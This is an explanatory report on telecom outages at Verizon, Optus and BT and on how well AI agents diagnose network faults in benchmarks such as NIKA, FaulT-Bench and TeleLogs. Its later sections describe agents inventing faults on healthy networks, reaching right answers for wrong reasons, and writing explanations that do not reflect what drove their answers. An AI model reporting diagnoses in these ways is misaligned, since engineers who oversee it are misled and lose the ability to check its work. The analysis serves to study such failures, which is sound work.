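On 14 January 2026, many Verizon customers across the US lost calls and texts for at least ten hours, and the outage-tracking site Downdetector received more than 2.3 million user reports. Six days later, Verizon said that "this was a software issue", that it was conducting a full review, and that it had no sign of a cybersecurity problem, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by ‘Software Issue’* (2026). Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, had already complained in a letter to Verizon's chief executive that the company had not sufficiently explained the cause. Garbarino (2026) asked for a briefing by 23 January.

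The FCC opened an inquiry and invited comments until 16 March. In its notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026), the FCC asked mostly about the effects on customers and emergency services and how Verizon had communicated with them. As of early December 2026, neither the FCC nor Verizon appears to have published a detailed explanation of the cause.

The FCC may well know more than the public does. The Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* explains that operators must file a final report within 30 days of discovering a major outage. The FCC presumes that these filings are confidential. It also publishes its own findings, but how long that takes varies widely. The FCC's *Incident Report April 27, 2021 Verizon Wireless Outage* (2021) came out within a week of a four-hour outage in southern California,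 while the findings on T-Mobile took four months and those on CenturyLink nearly eight. A wait of almost 11 months is long by comparison, but it isn't evidence of any particular cause.

"Software issue" could mean a faulty update, a hidden error like T-Mobile's, an automated change that went wrong, or a person's mistake in configuring software. Automation may have been responsible, since Verizon automates tens of millions of configuration changes a year, but no public evidence confirms or rules out that it was, or that an AI agent was involved.

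It is unclear how much of the ten hours Verizon's engineers spent diagnosing the fault and how much they spent on repairs. They may have found the fault in minutes and spent the rest of the day reconnecting phones, or they may have spent most of the day following a wrong explanation.

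## How staffing, outsourcing and practice affect diagnostic skill

How quickly engineers abandon a wrong explanation depends partly on who is there to correct them. The person who knows why a firewall needs special handling may have retired or work for a contractor in another country. A colleague who once knew the reason may have forgotten it because software has handled the firewall for years.

Published records seldom show which of these happened. One of the most detailed records is about Optus, whose emergency calls failed across several Australian states on 18 September 2025, less than two years after its national outage. The Optus board hired Kerry Schott, a former director of the national broadband company, to investigate, and published the review that December.

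### The sixteenth firewall

Optus had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade the software on 18 firewalls, which control what traffic may pass between parts of a network. The first 15 upgrades went well. The next was at an exchange in Regency Park, South Australia.

Before upgrading a firewall that faces customers, engineers divert calls to another part of the network, then lock the gateway behind the firewall so that it takes no new calls. The Regency Park firewall was a management firewall, a kind that engineers normally upgrade without diverting or locking anything, according to the trade newsletter CommsDay's account of the review, reprinted by TelSoc, an Australian telecoms association. Either method would have been safe, but between them Optus and Nokia locked the gateway without diverting the calls.

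The error developed over six weeks. Preparation began on 5 August, and some Optus engineers missed a planning meeting they should have attended. Optus chief executive Stephen Rue later called their absence "the first point of failure", according to Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage*. On 8 September an Optus engineer joined a remote briefing and assumed that this firewall had to be isolated. The engineer had doubts, checked with a colleague and approved the plan a week later, choosing isolation "to err on the side of caution". Optus therefore asked Nokia to lock the gateway but didn't clearly tell it to divert traffic first.

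None of the six earlier upgrades of this kind of firewall had involved a lock, including the latest, done only days before, but nobody escalated the difference.

On 17 September, Nokia's engineers in Chennai, India, picked a 2022 procedure that didn't automatically include a diversion, although engineers had used a newer procedure at the same exchange a few weeks before. Three Nokia reviewers didn't notice the missing diversion. Nokia also rated the change as both urgent and "no impact", and the inventory listed the firewall as low risk, so the change received neither a deeper engineering review nor scrutiny by a senior board. At Rogers, an algorithm had lowered the risk rating after a run of successes, but people chose the ratings for the Nokia change. It isn't clear whether the 15 successful upgrades had made them less wary.

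### Thirteen hours before Optus knew

Nokia locked the gateway at 12:17 a.m., and the first emergency call failed a minute later. Ordinary calls were interrupted only briefly, because phones registered again through other gateways. Each emergency call, however, needed a fresh registration attempt, and if that failed, the phone had to determine whether to try another gateway, another operator or an older kind of network.

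An old timer setting at Optus appears to have made phones less likely to switch to another network for emergency calls. The timer controls how long such a call keeps trying to connect. After regulators raised concerns about a Google phone that couldn't reach the emergency number again once a call had failed, Optus cut the timer from 600 seconds to 10 so that these phones would retry sooner. Google later fixed the fault in its software, but the timer stayed at 10 seconds. Other Australian operators use between 150 and 600. Schott found no other significant difference between how Optus and its competitors handled emergency calls.

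Laboratory tests showed that the phones behaved unpredictably. When Apple phones got no response for 10 to 12 seconds, they began searching for 3G, which Australia's operators had by then shut down. Some reached another operator after 40 to 60 seconds, and others never did. An engineer who found the timer set to 10 would have needed to know about an old fault in one phone to explain the setting, and about the behaviour of many other phones to predict its effect.

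Of 605 attempted emergency calls, 84 connected by another route through Optus and 66 connected through its competitors Telstra and TPG. The other 455 failed. Optus eventually linked the outage to two deaths, though coroners were still investigating in September 2026, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*.

An alarm appeared within minutes of the lock, and Nokia's engineers attributed it to the planned work. A second alarm appeared about half an hour later. Optus staff opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the firewall work was responsible, but nobody investigated further. The engineers who checked the network after the change missed a rising rate of failed calls.

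Two days after the outage, Rue said the company's monitoring had shown nothing abnormal (iTnews, *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*). Schott's account of the alarms contradicts this. But Rue also said Optus did not specifically monitor whether emergency calls got through, and Schott found the company tracked them only as a national total. If, for example, the affected regions normally make a tenth of the country's emergency calls and 75% of their calls fail, the national failure rate rises by only 7.5 percentage points, which in the middle of the night might be a handful of calls.

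Customers noticed the problem before the engineers did. From 10:13 a.m., five people contacted Optus to report, correctly, that they couldn't reach the emergency number. One of them asked for advice about buying a new phone. Call centre staff followed a script about whether the caller was in immediate danger, and none of them passed the reports on.

At 1:31 p.m. the South Australian ambulance service told Optus about the failed calls. Optus made test calls, declared a major incident 20 minutes later, and at 2:20 p.m. told Nokia to unlock the gateway. Service returned within minutes.

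Optus took 13 hours and 14 minutes to recognise that it had a fault, and another 49 minutes to order the right repair. Rogers's engineers also needed about 14 hours in 2022, but they knew from the start that their network was down and struggled to find the cause. The Optus fault was fairly easy to diagnose once somebody looked for it. The Optus delay is therefore better evidence of how engineers watch a network and interpret alarms than of how well they could trace a fault.

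The lock also lasted longer than it needed to. The firewall upgrade wasn't due until after midnight on 19 September. If Nokia had done all the work in one night, the gateway would have been locked for about six hours. Schott wrote that the reason for splitting the work was "not clear". Wilson (2025) quotes this passage in *Optus report whitewashes Australia's emergency phone breakdowns*, an article on the World Socialist Web Site.

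### Whether the engineers were careless

Schott counted at least ten mistakes and concluded that only "a lack of care about a critical service" and a lack of discipline in following procedure could explain them. The opposition senator Henderson says in *Minister, when it comes to calling triple zero* that Schott later described a "culture of carelessness" at Optus in evidence to the Senate. Rue had already told senators that the outage was "totally personnel failure" and not a failure of design or control, according to Information Age's *Deadly wrong Optus grilled over fatal Triple Zero outage*. Optus's chairman promised financial penalties for staff and dismissals "in appropriate cases".

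The software engineer Lorin Hochstein criticized this explanation in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*. Hochstein's main complaint is that Schott listed bad decisions without finding out why they had seemed reasonable to the people who made them. Somebody had a reason for rating the change "no impact". The engineers who missed the rising failure rate may have been using a dashboard that made it hard to see. Schott reported that Nokia had chosen the 2022 procedure "for reasons that are unclear", and Hochstein thinks an investigator should have found out those reasons. Hochstein acknowledges that Schott may have been unable to reach the people who knew.

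Hochstein also argues that none of the ten mistakes involved a failure to follow a process, since the engineer who locked the gateway carried out the approved procedure correctly. That is right about the central error but not about all ten, because engineers missed a meeting they should have attended and a wrong rating let the work avoid a review. The engineer who locked the gateway worried about the firewall, consulted a colleague and added a precaution, which a careless engineer would be unlikely to do. This engineer either didn't know that a lock is safe only after a diversion, or assumed that Nokia would take care of the diversion. It isn't clear from the public accounts which it was. Better training would help in the first case and a clearer handover in the second.

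The response to the alarms is harder to defend, though blaming alarms on planned work may have been an ordinary habit. Suppose a team does 200 upgrades a year, each upgrade sets off two alarms, and one upgrade goes wrong. An engineer who blames every alarm on the planned work will be right about 398 of the 400 but will miss the failed upgrade. Schott found it "astounding" that staff could overlook alarms for this reason, because the work might be causing an unexpected problem. A test call through the locked gateway would have exposed the fault in the first hour. Software that suppresses alarms during planned changes, which Xona Partners recommended after the Rogers outage, could also hide alarms from a real fault unless engineers list beforehand which alarms the work should cause.

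Optus changed the design of its system afterwards, which suggests that staff error was not the only cause. It returned the timer to 600 seconds, and it now makes about 2,000 test calls to the emergency number every day, spread over small regions, as TelSoc (2026) reports from a Senate hearing. Punishing staff could also make others less willing to speak up. Schott observed that morale in Nokia's offshore operations seemed poor, which might discourage staff from challenging errors. Optus engineers who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may become just as reluctant.

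The regulator has not resolved the dispute. ACMA (2026) took Optus to the Federal Court in July, alleging that on 1,005 occasions the company did not give callers access to the emergency service or carry their calls. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per contravention, or about A$251 million in total. The allegations concern whether calls got through, not what the engineers understood. ACMA says it will not comment further while the case is before the court.

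### Who held the knowledge

Optus brought in Nokia to run network operations from 2018, and some of the work later moved to India, according to ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage*. In the article's account, outsourcing caused Optus to lose control of its own network.

The sequence of errors supports this only in part. Optus told senators that Nokia had used an outdated manual, as iTnews reported in *Optus takes on 450 staff to address triple zero crisis*. That is true, but Optus's own staff had missed the meeting, written the unclear request and failed to reply when Nokia told them the work would go ahead that night. The knowledge had not disappeared either, since the engineers who did the six earlier upgrades had used a safe method and a suitable written procedure was available.

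The arrangement seems to have had no one who could see both the request and the procedure and also knew which calls depended on the gateway. Outsourcing makes such people rarer. An engineer in Chennai may treat a customer's instruction as an order, and an engineer in Australia may assume the contractor has a procedure for everything. Schott called the companies' relationship transactional and suggested Optus consider working with Nokia more as a partner.

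Optus is ending the arrangement instead. In May 2025, four months before the outage, its board decided to bring Nokia's work in-house by May 2027, and Rue then sped up the transfer, according to iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*. By February 2026, parts of the operations centre had moved, and Rue told senators that all of it would return to Australia. Optus was also hiring 150 people to improve its procedures and expected its Australian workforce to grow from about 6,800 to about 7,500 within a year.

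Moving the work to Australia won't automatically transfer what Nokia's engineers know about Optus's equipment. Some of them may have handled it for years and learned things that nobody wrote down. Their replacements will at first know less. A faster handover shortens the time that two companies share responsibility, but it also gives the replacements less time to learn from Nokia's engineers.

### BT's unfamiliar backup

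A British outage provides clearer evidence that engineers lacked practice. BT answers the UK's 999 emergency calls and passes them to the police, fire and ambulance services. At 6:24 a.m. on Sunday 25 June 2023, an error in a server's configuration file began to disrupt this service. Call handlers' computers restarted whenever a call arrived, the system logged people out, and calls dropped as handlers tried to transfer them.

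BT's staff could not work out why 999 calls were failing, so after about an hour they tried to switch to a standby system. The attempt failed through human error, which Ofcom's *BT fined 17.5m for 999 call handling failures* attributes to poorly documented instructions and the team's unfamiliarity with the process. For about an hour nobody could get through. A second attempt worked, but the standby system had less capacity and fewer functions than the main one. The disruption lasted about ten and a half hours and affected roughly 14,000 calls.

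Switching systems was a sensible choice, because it didn't require anyone to know what was wrong. An operator with a good backup can restore service first and diagnose later. But staff then need to be skilled at switching instead of diagnosis, and BT's team had mastered neither. Ofcom, the UK regulator, concluded in its *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023) that BT had lacked an adequate backup and clearly defined, tested procedures for dealing with such failures. It fined BT £17.5 million, reduced by 30% from £25 million because BT admitted liability and settled.

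The team may have been "unfamiliar" with how to make the switch because its members had forgotten or because they had never learned. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills applies only if they once had the skill, and Ofcom did not say in its published findings whether they did.

An operator can hold regular rehearsals and still have an unpractised team. Suppose 40 people work shifts in groups of five, and the operator rehearses the switch once a year with whichever group is on duty. Each person will practise it about once every eight years. An auditor would accept the record of annual rehearsals, but on most nights nobody in the room would have done the switch recently.

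### Did automation or the shortage of staff come first?

None of the ten mistakes Schott listed, and none of Ofcom's findings against BT, concerns automation or retirement. The more general evidence on staffing is weak. Wilson says Optus lost 3,000 jobs in a decade. BT announced in May 2023, a few weeks before the 999 failure, that it would cut up to 55,000 jobs by 2030, including contractors. It attributed about 10,000 of the cuts to digitisation and AI. Neither total shows how many of the people leaving could diagnose a network fault. Many of the BT jobs involved building the company's fibre network, work that would end anyway.

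A shortage of engineers may often come before automation, so these numbers don't necessarily mean that operators automated, dismissed their engineers and then found that nobody understood the network. Mobile operators, for example, asked for SON because their engineers already couldn't keep up with the tuning. If an operator can't hire enough engineers, the work might not get done at all without automation, and in that case engineers lose no practice when software does it.

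But a shortage that begins for other reasons can become permanent once an operator automates. Suppose a NOC has 20 engineers, two retire each year, and the operator can find only one replacement a year. After five years it has 15, and it buys software to handle routine faults. The software reduces the remaining engineers' workload, but recruits used to learn the job on those faults. The operator now has less reason to hire recruits and fewer easy cases to teach them with. When the next experts retire, the shortage will look like a reason to automate more, although the earlier automation helped cause it.

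Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations from headcounts alone. They would need to know, for each operator, when people left, which tasks the software took over, and how well engineers diagnosed faults before and after these changes. No operator seems to have published such a record.

### Skill loss measured in other work

No published study appears to have measured whether network engineers lose diagnostic skill after software takes over part of their work. An operator could test this by having engineers diagnose recorded faults by hand before it introduces the software, and comparable faults a year later. For now, the closest measurements come from medicine and programming.

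*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) is a study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. The doctors then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

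The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. This suggests that doctors who had worked with the AI became worse within three months at finding growths without it.

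However, this was an observational study, and the introduction of AI was not the only change. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, about 74% more than in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. They also found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations that used AI, a lower rate than before they had it. Dependence on the AI could explain part of that, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered the later rates both with and without AI.

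A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic recruited 52 programmers who knew the language Python but not Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Each programmer had to complete two short tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, and the other group averaged 67%. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

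The widest gap was on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails), the part of programming most like diagnosing a network. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and probably learned from having to resolve them on their own. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain ideas scored 65% or more, while those who left the coding to it scored below 40%. But these groups were small and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

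The programmers failed to gain a new skill rather than losing an existing one, so they resemble a new recruit in a NOC more than an engineer with 20 years' experience. The experiment also lasted only one session, which was too short to show whether the AI group would have caught up with more practice.

The Polish doctors are closer to experienced engineers, but they look for the same kind of growth several times a day, alone and within minutes, so a small decline in skill shows up quickly in the figures. An engineer may meet a national routing failure once in a career, with more time and with colleagues to consult, and had almost no practice at it even before automation. Routine faults are a better comparison, since engineers once diagnosed them every week. Skill at those could well decline when software takes them over, but neither study can be used to estimate how far or how fast, or how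 much the decline would slow an engineer down in a major outage.

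## How well AI agents diagnose network faults

If engineers get less practice with routine faults, operators depend more on the software that diagnoses those faults. Operators need to know how often an AI agent finds the right cause, and whether an engineer can tell when it hasn't. Since 2025 researchers have published many measurements of agents' accuracy, mostly on simulated or emulated networks. Those measurements provide much less evidence on whether engineers can recognize a wrong diagnosis.

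### From an alarm to a repair

An agent often starts from a trouble ticket with a vague complaint, for example that one customer's traffic has slowed down. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that follow. The agent collects alarms and logs from around the time of the slowdown and queries a map of the network to see which equipment the customer's traffic uses. It lists possible causes and picks a measurement to help choose between them. A tool takes the measurement, perhaps by making one switch record delays, and the agent uses the result to revise its list and pick the next test. The agent repeats this until it settles on a cause or runs out of permitted steps.

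The agent may then write a repair, such as a corrected router configuration. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) favours a design in which the language model proposes a change and other systems verify, authorise and carry it out.

Engineers follow much the same procedure by hand. A single incident can set off hundreds of alerts, and large providers resolve more than 200 incidents a week manually, according to Wang and colleagues.

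### One alarm with two causes

Suppose router A reports that it has lost its OSPF neighbour, router B. Either a cut cable or a crash of B's routing software would cause this alarm. In the operator's records, cable faults caused seven in ten such alarms.

Fifty other routers may also have logged the loss of B. Both causes would have produced the same 50 entries, so these logs leave the odds at 7 to 3. An agent that answers "cable" at this point will be right 70% of the time, and its report can cite 50 real log entries as support.

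Checking whether A's port towards B is up distinguishes the two causes. If the port is down, the link has failed and somebody may have to visit the site. If the port is up but A's list of neighbours is empty, the fault is in the routing software or its settings, which an engineer can probably correct remotely. *SADE* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of the same name that has to check the port before it chooses which kind of fault to investigate.

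Sometimes the first test misses the fault. In one of SADE's trials, the test found no packet loss on any of the 70 paths across a data-centre network. A filter on one router was blocking BGP messages, but the network had enough spare routers to keep traffic flowing. SADE found the filter because it was instructed to inspect every device's rules if the first scan found nothing.

### Scores on mobile network faults

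*Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2025) introduced TeleLogs, the best-known telecom test, which is built from simulated drive tests. In each problem, a phone in a moving car crosses an area with 5G coverage, and its download speed falls below 600 Mbps. The model receives a table of measurements and antenna settings and must choose one of eight causes, such as an antenna tilted too far down or too many handovers. Random guessing would score 12.5%. The best general-purpose open model tested, Qwen3 32B, scored 33.8%. A model of similar size that the researchers trained on TeleLogs problems scored 95.9%.

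The GSMA, which represents mobile operators, includes TeleLogs in its Open-Telco benchmarks. It launched the second version of these benchmarks in October 2025, according to Khalifa University's *6G Research Centre* (2025). AT&T's Andy Markus, quoted by IEEE ComSoc, said a small model fine-tuned by the company had beaten GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 on the task. In January 2026 OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B scored 38, according to the *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset*. It answered only 100 of the 586 questions that Open Telco AI lists in the full set, so the score could be off by nearly ten points either way.

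Powell reports in *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live* that models adapted to telecoms have since taken the top three places across the GSMA's benchmarks, with AT&T's OTel 2.0 first. Models can also improve without special training. Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*, found that ordinary models often invented facts or reasoned inconsistently about 5G faults. The team got better results on TeleLogs and another data set by organising the measurements first and making the model follow a set decision path.

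Finding a fault and writing the repair are different skills. In the October 2025 results, even the top models scored under 30 at turning a plain-language request into valid network settings (Powell, *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI*). Newer models may do better, but a high TeleLogs score doesn't show that an agent's repairs will work.

TeleLogs is also easier than real diagnosis in some ways. The model gets all the data it needs and a list that contains the answer, and each problem has a single cause. Real faults with reliable labels are hard to obtain. Rossi and Zhang explained in *Landing AI on Networks* (2022) that labelling them takes skilled engineers many hours, and that business and legal constraints limit what companies will share.

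### Scores on emulated networks

A more demanding kind of test requires agents to collect the evidence themselves. Wang and colleagues built NIKA, a benchmark in which real routing software runs on an emulated network. The researchers introduce a fault, and the agent investigates with more than 30 tools. It has to report whether there is a fault, where it is and what caused it. Three models each attempted 150 incidents twice.

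| Model | Detected a fault | Located it | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5 located 97% of link failures but only 58% of faults in which traffic or programs competed for limited capacity. For these less obvious faults, it tended to give a vague diagnosis such as "link unstable", even when the equipment's error counters pointed to something more specific. The detection scores are of limited use because every network in the test had a fault, so a program that always reported one would have scored 100%.

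SADE did better on NIKA, correctly diagnosing 382 of 523 incidents (73%). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, diagnosed 271 with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and NIKA's own agent diagnosed 268 with GPT-5. SADE's advantage over Claude Code came from helper scripts and 15 sets of troubleshooting instructions that people had written for it, based on a method Cisco teaches network engineers.

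Some of the incidents in NIKA contained no fault, even though the answer key listed one. SADE's developers examined 39 cases and found that the software meant to create the fault sometimes failed to do so. SADE received the lowest mark in 17 of the 39. When the developers made sure that every fault was present, it received the top mark in all of them. They had used these cases to develop SADE, so the perfect result isn't a fair measure of its accuracy, but the change in marks shows how much a faulty answer key can distort a score. They couldn't check all 523 test incidents in the same way.

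### When nothing is wrong

A NOC also receives complaints about networks that are working properly. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same group, includes such complaints among its 200 troubleshooting scenarios. The ticket described a real fault accurately in 80 scenarios and named the wrong device or cause for a real fault in 48. The network was healthy in the other 72. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1, giving most of the credit for a correct diagnosis.

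SADE, Claude Code and NIKA's agent averaged 0.93 on accurate tickets. Misleading tickets made little difference when a fault existed. The agents averaged 0.96 when the ticket named the wrong device and 0.91 when it gave the wrong cause, because they followed the traces left by the real fault instead of the ticket.

The agents did worse on healthy networks. Typically an agent established that the reported problem wasn't happening, then kept looking until it found a harmless oddity to blame. SADE did this most often, apparently because its extra procedures turned up more oddities. The grader still rated its reasoning on these cases the best of the three.

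The researchers also rewrote the tickets for the healthy networks but left the networks unchanged. The table shows the share of completed investigations that ended in a false alarm.

| How the customer reported the problem | SADE | Claude Code | NIKA's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 24% | 11% | 16% |
| Non-technical, sure of the cause | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Non-technical, unsure of the cause | 28% | 51% | 32% |
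| Unsure, with no addresses or device names | 34% | 74% | 45% |

Confident but mistaken claims from customers did little harm, because the agent could test and reject them. Vague complaints were much harder to diagnose, and on the vaguest tickets Claude Code ran out of steps in 49% of its runs and gave no answer. The researchers wrote the tickets themselves, so the mix in a real NOC may be easier or harder.

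Even a modest false alarm rate can produce more false reports than true ones if most tickets don't come from network faults. Suppose 1,000 tickets arrive and 100 describe real faults. An agent that finds 93 of them, and raises a false alarm on 24% of the other 900 tickets, will report 309 faults, of which 216 don't exist. With a false alarm rate of 11%, it will report 192, and slightly more than half of those will be false. An engineer who acts on every report would spend most of their time repairing healthy equipment, and each needless repair could cause a new fault.

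All these tests used models older than the strongest ones available in December 2026, which would probably score higher. The newer models are less certain to be better at recognizing when nothing is wrong, because SADE was better than Claude Code at finding faults but raised more false alarms on ordinary tickets.

### Results from working networks

Alibaba Cloud's BiAn has the clearest published accuracy figure from a production network. It identified the faulty device in 95.5% of 357 incidents, according to its developers' results, which Wang and colleagues cite. This figure isn't comparable to GPT-5's 68.7% on NIKA. BiAn was designed for one company's network and could draw on records of past incidents there. Its developers haven't released the data, so outsiders can't tell how difficult the incidents were. Naming the faulty device is also easier than explaining what went wrong with it.

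Telecom operators have mostly published figures that don't show how many diagnoses were right, such as the reductions in repair time that Telkomsel and China Mobile measured themselves. Repairs can get faster because an agent finds causes sooner, but also because it opens tickets sooner or the operator changed its staffing at the same time.

Emulated networks also differ from real ones in that the agent's tools normally work, whereas in a large outage they can fail. The SADE paper acknowledges that its tests left out delayed measurements and failures of the monitoring system itself. Such conditions occurred at Rogers, where engineers had no logs at first, and at CenturyLink, where overloaded equipment stopped responding. An agent that relied on the same management network would have lacked the same information as the engineers.

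### Right answers without the right reasons

An engineer who can't repeat the whole investigation has to judge a diagnosis by the reasons given for it. Some recent benchmarks therefore grade the steps an agent takes to reach a diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself.

The original OpenRCA benchmark grades only the final answer. It gives an agent records from software systems and a half-hour window in which something failed. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), the agent must name the component, reason and start time of one or two faults. It earns a point only if everything matches. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%.

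Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *OpenRCA 2.0*, the successor to OpenRCA, from 500 cases in which they caused the faults deliberately. Because they knew where each fault began, they could trace its effects forward to the symptom and record every step. On average, eleven leading models found the exact set of causes in only 20.7% of cases. They named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in 61.5%. If both figures are shares of all cases, about a fifth of the answers that named a faulty service lacked a verified path to the symptom.

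Coding agents have a similar problem. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study in which between 0.5% and 23.2% of their successful repairs, depending on the model, came from a chaotic or unverified process. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) checks whether an agent collected the evidence it needed, and its analysis includes gaps in the evidence behind correct diagnoses.

Researchers have also catalogued how AI agents' reasoning goes wrong. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* covers six models and 48,000 simulated failures in cloud software. The University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis* lists errors such as sticking to a belief despite contrary evidence and repeating steps without making progress. These errors were most pronounced in smaller models.

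Lucky answers matter because they can become wrong when the causes of faults change. In the example of the two routers, an agent that always answers "cable" will look competent while cables cause most of the faults. If the operator then installs a faulty software update on all its routers, the agent's accuracy will fall sharply when the engineers most need it, but its reports will look the same as before.

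### Whether the explanation matches what drove the answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what led the model to its answer. An explanation can be accurate about the network without being faithful. The 50 log entries the agent quoted were genuine, and an engineer who checked them all would find no mistake, but the agent answered "cable" because cables are usually the cause.

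One way to test this is to change something that shouldn't affect the answer and see whether the answer changes. Tseng and colleagues did so by rewriting the tickets. When the customer sounded unsure and stopped asking for a particular repair, Claude Code's false alarms rose from 7% to 51%. The network was the same, so the wording must have influenced the diagnosis. If the agent's report blamed a harmless router setting and didn't mention the wording, an engineer reading it would have no hint that the wording had mattered.

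Sana and colleagues similarly shuffled the order of the tables and the labels of the causes in TeleLogs. Their largest model's score fell by less than three points, which suggests that it relied mainly on the measurements. The smallest model's score fell from 87.6% to 75.9%, so some of its correct answers probably depended on the layout of the question. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* reports that an agent's estimates of when a fault began tended to cluster at the start or end of the period it was given, so the agent may sometimes have taken the time from the question instead of the data.

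Developers train these models in ways that do little to make their explanations faithful. For TeleLogs, Sana and colleagues had two models work through each problem, kept only the explanations that reached the right answer, and had another model rewrite them in a short, orderly form without the false starts. They trained their own model to imitate these rewrites, then rewarded it for correct answers alone. They did not check at either stage whether the explanations described how the model had reached its conclusions. The rewrites are easier to read, but an engineer could have used the false starts to see which other causes were hard to rule out.

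The tests above don't show whether engineers would notice a bad diagnosis. They graded agents against an answer key or with another language model, and no engineer had to decide whether to accept the result. An operator's approval figures don't show this either. If an agent is right in 90 of 100 cases and engineers approve 90 of its diagnoses, they may have approved exactly the right ones, or they may have approved all ten wrong ones and rejected ten correct ones. To find out, an experimenter would have to show engineers some diagnoses known to be wrong and count how many they caught, with and without the agent's explanation.

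### What the engineer learns from a correct diagnosis

Suppose an agent working on the data-centre network with the blocked BGP messages finds the filter, removes it and reports "BGP filter removed, service normal". The diagnosis is correct, but the engineer doesn't learn that the network had been running without one of its spare routers, that a test of all 70 paths couldn't reveal this, or who added the filter. If the filter was protecting against something, the engineer now understands the network less well than before, because a protection has gone and nobody on the team knows it existed.

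An engineer who had found the filter by hand would have learned most of this, though the repair would have taken longer. A fuller report could include much of it in a few sentences: traffic was taking other routes, the agent had ruled out a broken link because the port was up, and the BGP connection should return once the filter was gone. The engineer could then check the port and watch for the connection to return. Such a report would cover all three parts of operator comprehension.

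*JustDiag!* (2026) describes an agent designed to record and report the evidence for each possible cause, the contradictions it couldn't resolve, and whether it stopped because it had solved the case or because it was still uncertain. The last item may be the most useful to an engineer on call overnight, because it identifies unresolved cases, which need a person.

Explanations seemed to help the programmers who asked an AI assistant for them, but engineers learn from a report only if they read it and think about it. An engineer with 40 repaired faults to review may read only the first line of each report.

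### Better comprehension or an untestable summary

People who expect agents to restore comprehension can point out that engineers have often worked with very little understanding of their networks. At T-Mobile, an agent that read every routing weight in the region might have caught the wrong ones before engineers shut down the fibre link. An agent could do this before each intervention, which no team has time to do. SADE's average investigation of a mid-sized network cost $1.44, so an operator could afford to run one for every ticket and every planned change. The agent also leaves a record of each test, and a new recruit can ask it at any hour why it ruled out a broken cable. On this view, agents should be compared with the tired and poorly informed teams who handled the outages of the past decade rather than with an ideal engineer.

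Others fear that engineers will get a summary they cannot test. SADE processed a median of 344,000 tokens (word fragments) per incident, probably with some text counted more than once. Even a tenth of that would be around 26,000 words, which would take well over an hour and a half to read. During an outage, an engineer will instead read the summary, and the agent selects what goes into it. When an agent reports a fault on a healthy network, its report could consist of true observations and still reach the wrong conclusion. An engineer who doubts a summary must either repeat the investigation, with skills that may have faded, or run a second agent, which may share the first one's weaknesses.

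The evidence favours the first view when a diagnosis leads to a prediction that an engineer can check in a minute or two. For example, agents locate dead links very reliably, and anyone who can log in to the router can confirm that the port is down. The second view is stronger for congestion, vague complaints and failures with several causes, where agents make more mistakes and no single measurement can confirm or rule out a diagnosis.

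Checking whether a repair worked is a good way to test a diagnosis when the whole system can be restarted in a laboratory. *Executable Ground Truth* (C and Yashwanth) did this with software faults by running the repaired program again, and three of its six models fixed all five faults. On a live network, service may improve for some other reason, as it did when CenturyLink isolated a device in San Antonio that wasn't the source of its trouble. An agent that took the improvement as proof of its diagnosis would have closed the ticket while the faulty card was still running in Denver.

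## Practices that keep engineers able to diagnose and intervene

An engineer who doubts a diagnosis, whether it came from a colleague or an AI agent, has to reach the equipment, check the claim and undo whatever caused the trouble. Operators can protect that ability with a few practices, most of which predate AI agents. Nearly all the evidence for these practices comes from outages in which an operator lacked one, so it shows the harm a missing practice can do better than it shows how often the practice works.

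### Reaching the equipment

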